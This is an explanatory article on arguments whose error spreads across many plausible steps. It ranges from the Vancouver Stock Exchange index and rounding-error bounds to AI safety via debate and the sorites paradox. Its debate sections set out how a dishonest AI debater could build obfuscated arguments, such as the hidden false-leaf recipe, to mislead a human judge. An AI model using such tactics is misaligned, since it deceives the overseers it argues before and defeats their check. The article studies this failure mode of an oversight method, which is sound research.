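# Arguments whose error is spread across many individually plausible steps

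## What does it mean for an error to be spread across many steps?

An argument can reach a false conclusion even though a careful reader would accept each of its steps. The same happens in calculations, forecasts and plans. People usually check long reasoning by looking for the step that is wrong, but this works badly when the error consists of thousands of small inaccuracies, none large enough to object to. This has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence research, where people want to check long arguments that they could not have produced themselves. A *step* here means one inference or sub-claim that a judge can assess on its own, and the *judge* is the person or computer program that has to decide whether to accept the conclusion.

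An error in the Vancouver Stock Exchange index built up over many steps of simple arithmetic. The exchange introduced the index in 1982 at 1,000 points. Less than two years later, it had lost nearly half its value, although the stocks in it had risen by about 10 percent on average (Szpiro, 2006, *The Secret Life of Numbers*). The exchange's computer recalculated the index about 2,800 times on an average day and cut off each result after the third decimal, according to a November 1983 Wall Street Journal report reproduced in the blog post *Why Round When Truncating Is So Much Easier?*. For example, it stored 540.32567 as 540.325 instead of rounding it to 540.326. It calculated each new value from the stored one, so the losses accumulated.

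Floyd's unpublished one-page note *Many a nickle makes a muckle* (1985) takes the final figures from the Toronto Star. After 22 months the index stood 574.081 points below its correct value of 1098.892, which puts it at 524.811, or 48 percent of that value.

Small cuts alone can account for a loss of this size. Cutting a number off after three decimals loses between 0 and just under 0.001, or 0.0005 on average, so 2,800 cuts a day lose about 1.4 points. At 21 trading days a month, the exchange made roughly 1.3 million updates in 22 months, which gives a predicted loss of about 650 points. Floyd assumes that the computer carried four decimals and dropped the fourth. The dropped digit then averages 4.5, so the average loss is 0.00045 and the predicted total is about 580. This is close to the actual 574 partly by luck, since the newspapers disagree on the details (1,400 stocks or 1,500, 2,800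 changes a day or as many as 3,000) and the loss did not build up evenly. After a year the index stood at 725 instead of 960, so more than half of the shortfall came in the last ten months.

If the computer had rounded to the nearest thousandth, it would still have made an error at almost every update, but each error would have been at most 0.0005, and upward about as often as downward. *Sample variance of rounded variables* (2021) sets out the usual assumption that rounding errors spread evenly over an interval as wide as the rounding unit. Rounding to the nearest unit instead of rounding down only shifts that interval to centre on zero. The typical size of one error (its standard deviation) is the unit divided by $\sqrt{12}$, here about 0.00029. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum of $n$ errors is $\sqrt{n}$ times that of one. The index would have been off by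 about 0.015 points after a day's trading, and by about a third of a point after the whole 22 months.

### Biased and unbiased errors

Suppose the errors of $n$ steps average $b$, which is their *bias*, and each also has a random part of typical size $s$. If the random parts are independent, the total error is about $nb$, give or take $s\sqrt{n}$. The total bias grows in proportion to $n$ and the random part only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so any nonzero bias contributes more than the random part once $n$ exceeds $(s/b)^2$.

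At Vancouver the bias was as large as the random errors and dominated from the start, but a much smaller bias would also have done damage. Suppose the computer had rounded to the nearest thousandth but also lost 0.00001 at each update, a hundredth of the last printed place. The bias would have overtaken the random drift after about 830 updates, well within the first day, and lowered the index by 13 points after 22 months. Yet someone who measured the errors of a hundred updates could not have detected it, because the average of a hundred random rounding errors is itself typically off by 0.00003, three times the bias. A chain may therefore be easily long enough for a bias to matter even when a sample of its steps is far too small to reveal it.

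Numerical analysts study how errors build up in computation. In their standard model, each operation multiplies the exact result by $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is at most some small $u$ in size. In the worst case, when every error is in the same direction, the accumulated factor after $n$ operations can differ from 1 by up to $nu/(1-nu)$, which is nearly $nu$ when $nu$ is small. Croci, Fasi and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic rounding*, trace back to von Neumann and Goldstine the idea of treating the errors as random and replacing $n$ by $\sqrt{n}$. This was a rule of thumb for decades, until Higham and Mary proved it for independent errors with an average of zero. A later version requires only that each error average zero whatever the earlier errors were. The accumulated error then stays below about $\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u$ with probability at least $1-2e^{-\lambda^2/2}$. For a million operations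 and $\lambda=4$, the limit is about $4{,}000u$ instead of $1{,}000{,}000u$, with less than one chance in a thousand of exceeding it.

This result depends mostly on the condition that errors average zero. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) describes the assumption of independent zero-mean errors as useful but not always realistic, and *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) also warns that the zero mean may fail in practice. In a small example from Croci and colleagues, a machine starts from 1 and adds, ten times, a quarter of the gap between 1 and the next number it can store. Rounding to the nearest number returns 1 every time, so all ten errors have the same sign. The same rule would have kept the Vancouver index accurate, but here it produces a bias. Whether errors are biased depends on both the rule and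 the numbers being rounded, and nobody can tell from a single step.

One remedy is to round up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close each neighbour is. A single error can then be up to twice as large as under ordinary rounding, but the errors average zero by construction and the $\sqrt{n}$ rule holds. *Implementation of a Low-Cost Navigation System Using Data Fusion* reports making this change on a small 16-bit processor because ordinary rounding errors often summed up quickly over the program's repeated passes, and the total became more accurate.

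Arguments in words have no rounding unit, but many of them rest on chains of estimates. If a forecast multiplies ten quantities and each is 10 percent too high, the product is 2.6 times too large. If each is instead 10 percent off in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.35 in either direction. A reader who regards 10 percent as a fair margin for any one estimate will accept all ten in both cases. In an argument, the arguer often pushes the errors the same way, because he wants a certain conclusion and can settle each doubtful point in its favour. So even if the $\sqrt{n}$ rule describes honest measurement well, it is a poor guide to an advocate's total error.

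### How much error a judge lets pass

Every judge accepts some error, and the *tolerance* is the largest error a judge will accept in a single step. A judge who allowed the Vancouver computer one unit in the last printed place would have accepted all 1.3 million cuts. A judge who allowed half a unit would have rejected about half of them and found the fault on the first day. But a stricter tolerance doesn't catch every error of this kind. A computer that lost exactly 0.0001 at each update would have passed the stricter test too, and would have lowered the index by about 130 points over the same period.

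Too strict a tolerance for error rejects sound arguments along with bad ones, since sound arguments also contain approximations. Programmers face the same trade-off when they test software. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, studied how they test kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors. A test typically compares a kernel's output with a reference and accepts any difference below a hand-picked limit. In one widely used library, a limit of 0.5 helped a real fault go undetected, and the repair tightened it to between 0.005 and 0.01. In another, the default limits of a standard testing tool rejected 24 percent of correct runs. The error that a correct program makes depends on its input. One kernel needed a limit 20 times wider on awkward inputs than on ordinary ones, so no single limit suited both. Shi also examined the histories of 11 libraries and estimated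 that programmers had loosened tolerances about two and a half times as often as they had tightened them.

### Three ways for a long argument to fail

Suppose the Vancouver computer had always rounded properly, but a clerk had once mistyped a price and knocked 574 points off the index. The final figure would have been just as wrong, but correcting that one entry would have restored the whole loss. Anyone who looked at the entry would have seen the mistake, but a check of one entry chosen at random would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of landing on it. A *hidden error* is one step, or a few, that are plainly false but that nobody involved can find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people arguing for wrong answers to physics problems could often build arguments with hidden errors. When both sides in a debate know that an argument is flawed and neither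 can find the flaw, researchers call it an *obfuscated argument*.

The exchange actually made a *diffuse error*, meaning many small errors, each acceptable for a single step, that together make the conclusion false. An error is easy to find because almost every update contains one, but each is less than a thousandth of a point. A person who defends any single update is therefore right about that update, and correcting it makes no noticeable difference. To bring the index within one point of its true value, the exchange would have had to correct more than 99.8 percent of the cuts. Floyd remarks that each error was insignificant, while the cumulative effect of a million of them was catastrophic.

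The exchange could still fix the fault in one place, because a single instruction in the program had produced every cut. Whether an error counts as diffuse therefore depends on what we count as a step. This one was diffuse if the steps are the updates, but not if they are the program's instructions. Vinod and McCullough (1999), in *The Numerical Reliability of Econometric Software*, stress that computer arithmetic is very different from pencil-and-paper arithmetic, and warn that users cannot safely assume their software is accurate. The errors in a verbal argument may also have a common cause, such as a habit of reading every study generously, but there is no program listing in which to find it.

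A third kind of failure lies in how steps relate to one another. A report may call a drug "safe" in its second paragraph, meaning that nobody died in the trial, and rely in its ninth on the drug being "safe", meaning that it has no serious side effects. Each statement is exactly true in its own sense, but the conclusion fails because the word has changed its meaning. Counting evidence twice has the same structure. If two witnesses each multiply the odds of a claim by ten, together they multiply the odds by a hundred if they are independent, but only by ten if they are repeating the same rumour. A similar problem arises when a numerical program reuses one rounded value in many places, which is why Shi's method tracks which errors come from the same rounding.

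Barnes and Christiano met several such failures in their experiments. Some debaters made ambiguous statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Some made only correct claims that added up to a misleading impression. In other cases, two claims each looked about as likely as not but could not both be true, so an opponent who gave each an even chance had conceded too much. As part of their fix, Barnes and Christiano added to each round the question of which answer is better given everything said in that round, so that debaters could dispute how the claims related. A flaw in how steps relate can thus sometimes be stated as a step of its own. This is harder with a diffuse error, because the added step would have to be about the sum of all the steps.

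### Debate before a judge

Much of the research on these failures comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems of about equal strength each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge, less capable than either system, then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training reinforces whatever wins. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which the paper presents as an empirical bet.

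"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists all the other considerations, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The debate follows one line of objection and reply until it reaches a point the judge can settle. If both debaters are strong and want to win, each will have chosen the most damaging reply available, so the line they followed is evidence about all the lines they left out.

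Other researchers use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question among themselves and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge, the only kind that matters here. Its record is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 human judges on scientific and technological topics that few laypeople know. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong model raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, whereas hearing from a single advocate did not help. When weaker AI models judged, debate brought no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes lowered accuracy. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which leaves little room for an error to spread across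 many steps. The results are good evidence that debate can move people away from mistaken beliefs, but we can learn little from them about long arguments.

Researchers usually picture a long argument as an *argument tree*. The main claim is at the top. Below it are the sub-claims that support it, each supported by further sub-claims, down to the *leaves*, which are claims small enough for the judge to decide directly. In Barnes and Christiano's trees, the sub-claims under a claim must together imply it, so an argument can fail because a leaf is false or because some sub-claims do not establish the claim above them. If every claim rests on two others, a tree twenty levels deep has about a million leaves, but the path from the main claim to any one leaf includes only twenty other claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the resulting strategy of breaking a problem down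 until a human can judge the leaves, then having the debaters explore only a limited path. A *recursive debate* does this by moving from a disputed claim to one of its sub-claims in each round.

In the Vancouver index example, the main claim is that 524.811 is the right value after 1.3 million updates. That claim depends on one claim about the first half of the updates and another about the second half. Each of those depends on claims about quarters, and so on for about twenty levels. The bottom level consists of the individual updates, each correct to within a thousandth of a point.

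Irving and colleagues saw that something like this could defeat their method. They considered a debate about a simulation in which every step includes random noise. A dishonest debater could choose the noise so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. The arithmetic resembles that of the index. Suppose a hundred independent steps each deviate upward by one standard deviation. About one step in six would deviate upward by at least that much by chance, so no single step is remarkable. Yet their sum is ten standard deviations above its expected value. If the noise follows a bell curve, a sum that high would occur by chance less than once in $10^{23}$ attempts. An honest opponent might sometimes expose the trick by finding a quantity in which the fluctuations visibly fail to cancel. Irving and colleagues doubted that such a quantity exists in general, and left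 the problem open.

### Why anyone would want to localise an error

To *localise* an error is to identify the particular step or steps that make the conclusion false. A judge wants this because even a weak judge can check a located flaw. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says that the proof's first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. The judge need not understand the whole proof, because the debaters can narrow the dispute to one inference and let the judge rule on that. Naming the *first* mistake also commits the accuser, who cannot move on to another lemma if the objection fails.

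Under the debate rules that Irving and colleagues propose, a debater wins by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments and may leave the rest unanswered, so a short debate can stand in for an enormous tree of possible arguments. This works when a flaw is plain once found, but if the error is spread across many steps, the honest debater has no step she can successfully challenge, because the error in each one falls within the judge's tolerance. For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other debater has overstated it. This helps with claims that are openly uncertain. But a debater can also overstate each of fifty points slightly, and the judge then needs a tolerance for overstatement, which brings back the same problem.

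Trainers also have a reason to find the bad statements in a debate. A system learns from rewards, and a single verdict on the whole debate rewards the winner's good and bad statements alike. If trainers knew which statements were bad, they could discourage only those. Irving and colleagues discuss a variant that goes in this direction, with a separate pair of agents for each round and a separate verdict on each pair. An agent speaking in the seventh round would then have no motive to defend a lie told in the second. But someone has to deliver those verdicts, and Irving and colleagues compare the task to watching the board game Go, in which an amateur can easily tell who won but finds it hard to say which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game laid out.

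## Can there be one false step that nobody can find?

A debater can deliberately build an argument with a hidden error, as Barnes and Christiano found in their physics debates. The obfuscated arguments they describe fail because of a few flawed steps, but are so large that a search is unlikely to find them. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

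A reader who commented on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that such an argument has to spread the *probability* of error over many leaves. The error itself stays in one place. Suppose that one of an argument's thousand steps is false and the debaters can't work out which. To them, each step has a 0.1 percent chance of being false, even though 999 of the steps are true and one is wrong.

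### A number with a factor that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that a security company set as a challenge to codebreakers. Nobody has published the two primes, yet anyone with a computer can quickly show that RSA-2048 is not prime. If an odd number $N$ is prime, then $2^{N-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $N$. For $N=91$ the remainder is 64, which proves that 91 is not prime without revealing that it is 7 times 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

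Suppose a dishonest debater wants to argue that 91 is prime. He divides the numbers from 2 to 9 into four intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of 91. (He can stop at 9 because a composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root.) The four claims together imply that 91 is prime, and only the claim about 6 and 7 is false.

The honest debater can find the false claim in seconds when the number is 91. With RSA-2048, she knows from the test that one of the intervals contains a factor, but she doesn't know which. If she challenges an interval at random, her opponent divides it into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. Suppose he always divides it into halves. If she could pick the half with the factor every time, she would reach the factor after about 1,024 choices. A debater who can reliably find the false claim can therefore factor the number,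 and much of the encryption used in banking depends on such factoring being infeasible.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this example in which the debater divides all the numbers up to $N$ into intervals. "Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" notes that up to two of the debater's claims are then false, one for each prime factor, and that the opponent's only option is to check every interval.

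The example still holds at the end of 2026. Rumours in late November that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048 did not prove true, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. In September an Anthropic engineer used the company's AI model Claude to help factor an 896-bit challenge number, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. The 2,048-bit RSA-2048 is far harder. Even if someone factored it, a dishonest debater could switch to a longer number, unless the new method was also fast for longer numbers.

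### Hiding one false leaf among many

Besides the factoring example, Barnes and Christiano give a construction in formal logic that works for any false claim $F$. It uses statements of the form $A \Rightarrow F$ ("if $A$, then $F$"), which logicians count as false only when $A$ is true and $F$ is false.

To argue for a false statement $F$, the dishonest debater chooses a statement $A$ that both debaters consider about 50 percent likely. He then claims $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$, which together imply $F$. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It is $A \Rightarrow F$ if $A$ is true, and $A$ otherwise. An opponent who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which claim to attack.

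He next chooses two more statements, $B$ and $C$, each also about 50 percent likely. He supports $A$ with $B \Rightarrow A$ and $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$, and he supports $A \Rightarrow F$ in the same way, using $C$. The argument now has four leaves, and exactly one is false:

| Truth of the chosen statements | The only false leaf |
|---|---|
| $A$ false, $B$ true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ false, $B$ false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |
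| $A$ true, $C$ true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |

When $A$ and $C$ are both true, both leaves under $A$ are true because they end in $A$. The statement $A \Rightarrow F$ is false because $A$ is true and $F$ is false. Since $C$ is true, $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ is also false. The last leaf is true because it starts from a false statement. If the three chosen statements are independent, each of the four cases has probability one quarter.

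He supports $A$ with $B \Rightarrow A$ rather than with $B$ because $B$ could be false even when $A$ is true, which would put a false leaf under a true claim. These false leaves would multiply as the tree grew, and an opponent would soon find one. $B \Rightarrow A$ is true whenever $A$ is, so a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false. After $d$ rounds of splitting, only one of the $2^d$ leaves is false. With twenty rounds, an opponent who guesses at every branch has about one chance in a million of reaching it.

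In ordinary language this would fool nobody. If $F$ is "the moon is made of cheese" and $A$ is "this coin landed heads", the debater has to maintain that if the coin landed heads, the moon is made of cheese. Barnes and Christiano's general recipe therefore uses better sub-claims. The debater looks for one that is related to his answer, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it makes the wrong answer easy to support. He argues that the sub-claim is true and implies his answer, then repeats the procedure on whatever his opponent disputes. After many rounds he is either defending something true or has collected false claims that he is allowed to assume, from which almost anything follows.

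The difficult part of the recipe is finding sub-claims that *both* debaters think are about 50 percent likely to be true. Two people who understand a subject well will often know whether a relevant sub-claim is true, and then they also know which half of the argument contains the flaw. The reader who commented on "Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" thought that spreading the probability of error happens to be easy with prime numbers but may often be hard elsewhere. The same reader suggested testing this by trying to write an obfuscated argument about the proof behind a primality test and seeing what difficulties arise.

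### Icebergs and a ball on a string

Barnes and Christiano thought they could write obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Their debaters knew a lot of physics, and their judges were online workers who knew little. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

One of the questions is what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt. Pure ice floating in fresh water leaves the level unchanged, because it pushes aside its own weight of water and then melts into that amount. A stone frozen into the ice makes the level fall, because once the stone sinks it pushes aside only its own volume. Most people find such questions confusing, and a debater can divide each case into sub-claims about the several forces and volumes involved.

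Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for the iceberg question and for questions about a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of the trees without looking at every claim. At every early branch, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. A reader noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater had given the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. She had doubted every part equally, so her knowledge of physics had not narrowed the search.

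This evidence is thin, as Barnes acknowledged. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, reviewed them and judged that people could get good at producing them with practice. They also hadn't systematically shown the transcripts to other experts, who might have spotted the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier work and that training would probably lead to it in some settings. A few trees written by the researchers are enough to show that such arguments exist in physics, but not how often a determined debater would succeed. The real rate could also be higher than in these trials because, as Barnes noted, people may not be naturally good at this strategy and AI systems may be better.

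### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

Obfuscated arguments do harm mainly because they look nearly the same to a judge as long honest arguments under attack. In both cases, one debater says that a flaw in the complicated argument is unlikely enough to trust it, the other says that a flaw is likely enough to reject it, and neither can point to one. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

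Suppose an argument has a million leaves, and the judge considers it equally likely that all are true or that exactly one is false. The judge checks a thousand leaves at random and finds nothing wrong. An argument with one false leaf would pass this check 99.9 percent of the time, so the judge's confidence that all are true should rise only from 50 to 50.025 percent. Even half a million checks would raise it only to 67 percent. A judge who could make that many checks wouldn't need a debate. As Barnes and Christiano point out, both sides could write out their whole arguments, and a program trained to imitate a human judge could read them.

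Random checks work much better if the argument can fail only when many leaves are false. If one leaf in a hundred had to be false, the same thousand checks would miss all of them less than once in 20,000 tries. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only when a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because a few flaws would not make it fail. They believe that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

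Honest arguments about physics also turned out to be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest trees for comparison. One had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The other, about the icebergs, had more than 20 claims and had reached a leaf in only one branch. In the iceberg tree, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim, because she had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages she could quote for it. She would have had to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy from both water and air.

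It would help the judge to know whether the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to defeat debate in practice. The honest debater defends her answer with a primality test and a proof that the test works. Her opponent can say that the proof contains a mistake he can't locate, just as she says about his intervals. She can reply that such a proof is far easier to check than a 617-digit number is to factor. So his failure to find a mistake is good evidence that there is none, while her failure to find the factor is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

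In other subjects, the honest debater may not be able to give this reply. It may be untrue, because a flaw in her argument really would be hard to find. She may not know whether it is true. Or she may know from many examples that it is true, but be unable to convey that knowledge to the judge. Even mathematicians, who check each other's work closely, misjudge how easily they would notice a mistake. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error in it.

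### Possible ways out

One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that the honest debater open a new debate about whether her opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes called that the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest debater could win the new debate. An experienced physicist may feel that an approach makes a problem messy and be unable to say much more than that. Barnes gave Filan the example of an argument about mechanics that looks fishy because arguments from energy are generally simpler. A person who knows no quantum physics has no such sense of what a reasonable argument in that field looks like, and the judge in a debate is usually in that position.

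An AI system might try to justify an intuition by how well it had worked in training. The system could state its performance on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. But neither debater will remember the result for every example, so the defence would itself be a huge argument that neither side can search. Barnes takes this as a sign that debate suits knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning much better than knowledge gained by finding patterns in data.

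Another reader suggested that each debater first write out a detailed argument in language the judge can understand. The honest debater could then quote any passage that lacks support, and her opponent would have to produce the sentences that support it. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how people would probably run debates in practice. But it works only if someone can write the argument down. A dishonest debater who had to list every possible factor of RSA-2048 up to its square root would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Honest experts face a milder form of this limit. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can be justifiably 90 percent sure of far more than they could prove to a layperson, step by step, in a reasonable time. The reasoning becomes very long without the concepts that experts use to shorten it.

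Barnes and Christiano considered whether obfuscated arguments can be detected because they differ from the reasoning that led the debater to the belief. For example, nobody comes to believe a number is prime by dividing the possible factors into intervals and checking none of them. But an honest debater may also have reached her answer through shortcuts and instinct, and in a debate she has to justify each shortcut or lay out the whole argument without it. A rule against arguments that differ from the debater's own reasoning would therefore punish her too.

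"Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" looks at a way to show that the dishonest debater doesn't know what he claims to know. The opponent multiplies two primes she has chosen and gives the product to a copy of him that has not seen the debate. If the copy claims that an interval has no factors when she knows that it has one, she can prove it wrong. The planted problem has to be indistinguishable from the real ones, because otherwise the copy could protect itself by answering "I don't know" whenever it recognized a planted problem. This is easy for products of primes but hard for some other problems. In a proof-of-work problem, for example, the solver has to find an addition to a given piece of data that makes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, return a required output. The opponent can't choose that output to suit an answer she already has, so it is hard for her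 to make even one such problem with a known answer.

### How later work describes the problem

Descriptions from 2025 involve very few false steps, usually one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a claim divided into sub-claims. Only one sub-claim is false, and the opponent can do no better than guess at random which one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds that under the classic rules a debater loses if she can't identify a flaw in her opponent's argument, and that an obfuscated argument lets a dishonest debater force a draw. Barnes told Filan that a debater who can force draws is as worrying as one who can win, because debates that always end in a draw give no training signal.

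The term "obfuscated argument" is also used more loosely. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses it for arguments that are persuasive but difficult for the judge to evaluate. This includes many arguments that an able opponent could refute in a sentence, which debate is designed to handle. An obfuscated argument in the strict sense is harder because the opponent cannot show what is wrong with it either.

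By October 2026 researchers had ways around the problem for some kinds of argument, but no general solution. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call it a major obstacle and prove a limit on what any rules of debate can achieve if they treat human judgement as a black box. Such rules can call for a ruling on any claim but can't exploit any pattern in how people reach their rulings. If the best available argument for a claim needs every one of its leaves to be true, the number of rulings needed to find a false sub-claim then grows in proportion to the number of leaves. Their own method avoids such searches by making the arguer lose whenever his opponent shows that the argument depends too heavily on individual sub-claims, but this means that an honest arguer with no sturdier argument also loses.

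## If every step is only slightly off, is any step false?

When an argument's error is spread across many steps, it is less clear that any step is false than when the error is hidden in one step. Philosophers have approached this question through an ancient puzzle about heaps, in which many tiny, plausible steps lead to an absurd conclusion. They disagree about whether one of those steps is false, and so about where the argument goes wrong.

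### The paradox of the heap

A million grains of sand can make a heap, and taking away a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If both claims are right, 999,999 grains also make a heap, and so do 999,998. Anyone who continues in this way will eventually conclude that one grain makes a heap. Written out in full, the argument has one starting claim and 999,999 conditionals (statements of the form "if A, then B"):

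- 1,000,000 grains make a heap.
- If 1,000,000 grains make a heap, so do 999,999.
- If 999,999 grains make a heap, so do 999,998.
- And so on, down to: if 2 grains make a heap, so does 1.
- Therefore, 1 grain makes a heap.

The argument uses only one rule, *modus ponens*, which lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and traces its name to *soros*, Greek for "heap". The same argument works for any word that clearly applies at one end of a series and clearly doesn't at the other, as long as neighbouring cases barely differ. Dieters reason like this when they tell themselves that one more chocolate won't affect their weight.

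A shorter version replaces all the conditionals with the single premise that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Most philosophers accept the reasoning in both versions and look for the fault in the premises.

### One false step that nobody can identify

Williamson (2016), an Oxford logician writing in the magazine Aeon, holds that a single grain makes the difference. Suppose that 600 is the smallest number of grains that make a heap. Then "if 600 grains make a heap, so do 599" is false, because its first half is true and its second half is false. No other conditional in the argument has that combination, so exactly one of the 999,999 is false. That conditional is the argument's only error, but nobody can know which one it is.

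On the epistemic view of vagueness, the paradox contains a hidden error, because "heap" has a boundary even though we don't know where it lies. Unlike the factors of RSA-2048, which a codebreaker could find with enough computing power, this boundary can't be found by counting grains more carefully. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, describes how the view explains people's hesitation and disagreement over borderline cases as ignorance of where the boundary lies.

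On Williamson's account, we can't know where the boundary is because knowledge requires a margin for error. If 600 grains is the fewest that make a heap, someone who judges that 600 grains make a heap is right. But she doesn't know it, because she would have judged the same of 599 grains and been wrong, so she is right only by luck.

The main objection is that nothing seems able to fix such a boundary. Williamson answers that the boundary depends on how speakers use the word. But nobody can survey all that use, and nobody knows the rule by which use determines the boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the view can therefore feel like a "just so" story.

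Williamson replies that people made their language but need not understand everything about it. If they use a word loosely, they have no firm basis for working out its limits. Williamson's *What makes it a heap?* (1996) argues that much of the resistance to this view comes from assuming that anyone who knew all the facts in precise scientific terms could work out every other truth. Without that assumption, a person could know the position of every grain and still not know whether the grains make a heap. These replies explain well why we couldn't find a boundary if there were one, but they give less reason to think there is one. To argue that there is, Williamson relies mainly on the success of standard logic, in which every statement is either true or false.

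Delia Graff Fara defended a variant in which the boundary moves with the speaker's interests and is never at the place the speaker is considering. Each conditional is then true while the speaker examines it. If Fara is right, a judge who checks the steps one at a time will correctly accept every one.

### A false step, but no particular one

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) treats vagueness as a gap in a word's meaning. Nobody has decided exactly how many grains make a heap, and we could fill the gap in many ways without misusing the word. Suppose we could reasonably set the smallest heap anywhere from 101 to 1,100 grains, which gives 1,000 ways of making "heap" precise. Fine counts a statement as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise. Philosophers call this approach supervaluationism.

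Each of the 1,000 ways makes exactly one conditional false, so the statement "some conditional is false" is true. But each makes a different conditional false, so no particular conditional is false on all of them. A judge can correctly reject the premises as a group, but would be mistaken to call any one of them false.

Critics object that if it is true that some conditional is false, it should be true of a particular conditional that it is false. Supervaluationists reply that it can be true that there is a cut-off without it being true of any particular number that it is the cut-off. "Heap" would have a sharp boundary only if this were true of some number, and they deny that it is.

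Fine compares the situation to ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing and someone says that he "went to the bank". The sentence is true if "bank" means a river bank and false if it means a money bank. But "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on either meaning, even though neither half is true on both. The comparison shows that such statements make sense, but the theory still requires giving up the ordinary rule that a true "some" statement has a true instance. Rosanna Keefe, another supervaluationist, accepts this because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

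Fine later abandoned the theory. In *The possibility of vagueness* (2015), he argues that vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases and not to any single one. Imagine a line of men, each slightly hairier than the last, and someone who has to answer "bald" or "not bald" for every man. Their complete list of answers is bound to be wrong. They may call everyone bald or nobody bald, or call a man bald after saying that someone with less hair is not. The only other possibility is to draw a sharp line between two men who look almost the same.

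Fine illustrates the idea with stepping-stones. A row of stones can be uneven although no stone is uneven by itself. But if every stone except the fourth is level, we can say that the fourth is responsible. In a long argument, a hidden error is like that fourth stone, whereas a diffuse error is like unevenness for which no single stone is responsible.

### How small doubts add up

Edgington offers a third answer, in which every conditional near the boundary falls slightly short of full truth. It rests on a theorem about probability by the philosopher Ernest Adams, which Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains through a conversation between students in a pub. The *uncertainty* $u$ of a statement is the probability that it is false. If premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ together imply a conclusion $C$, then

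$$u(C) \le u(A_1) + u(A_2) + \dots + u(A_n).$$

The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of each premise's probability of being false. Edgington illustrates this with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, laid lengthwise in a box of length 1. They must overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, if two premises are 90 and 80 percent likely, the probability that both are true is at least 70 percent.

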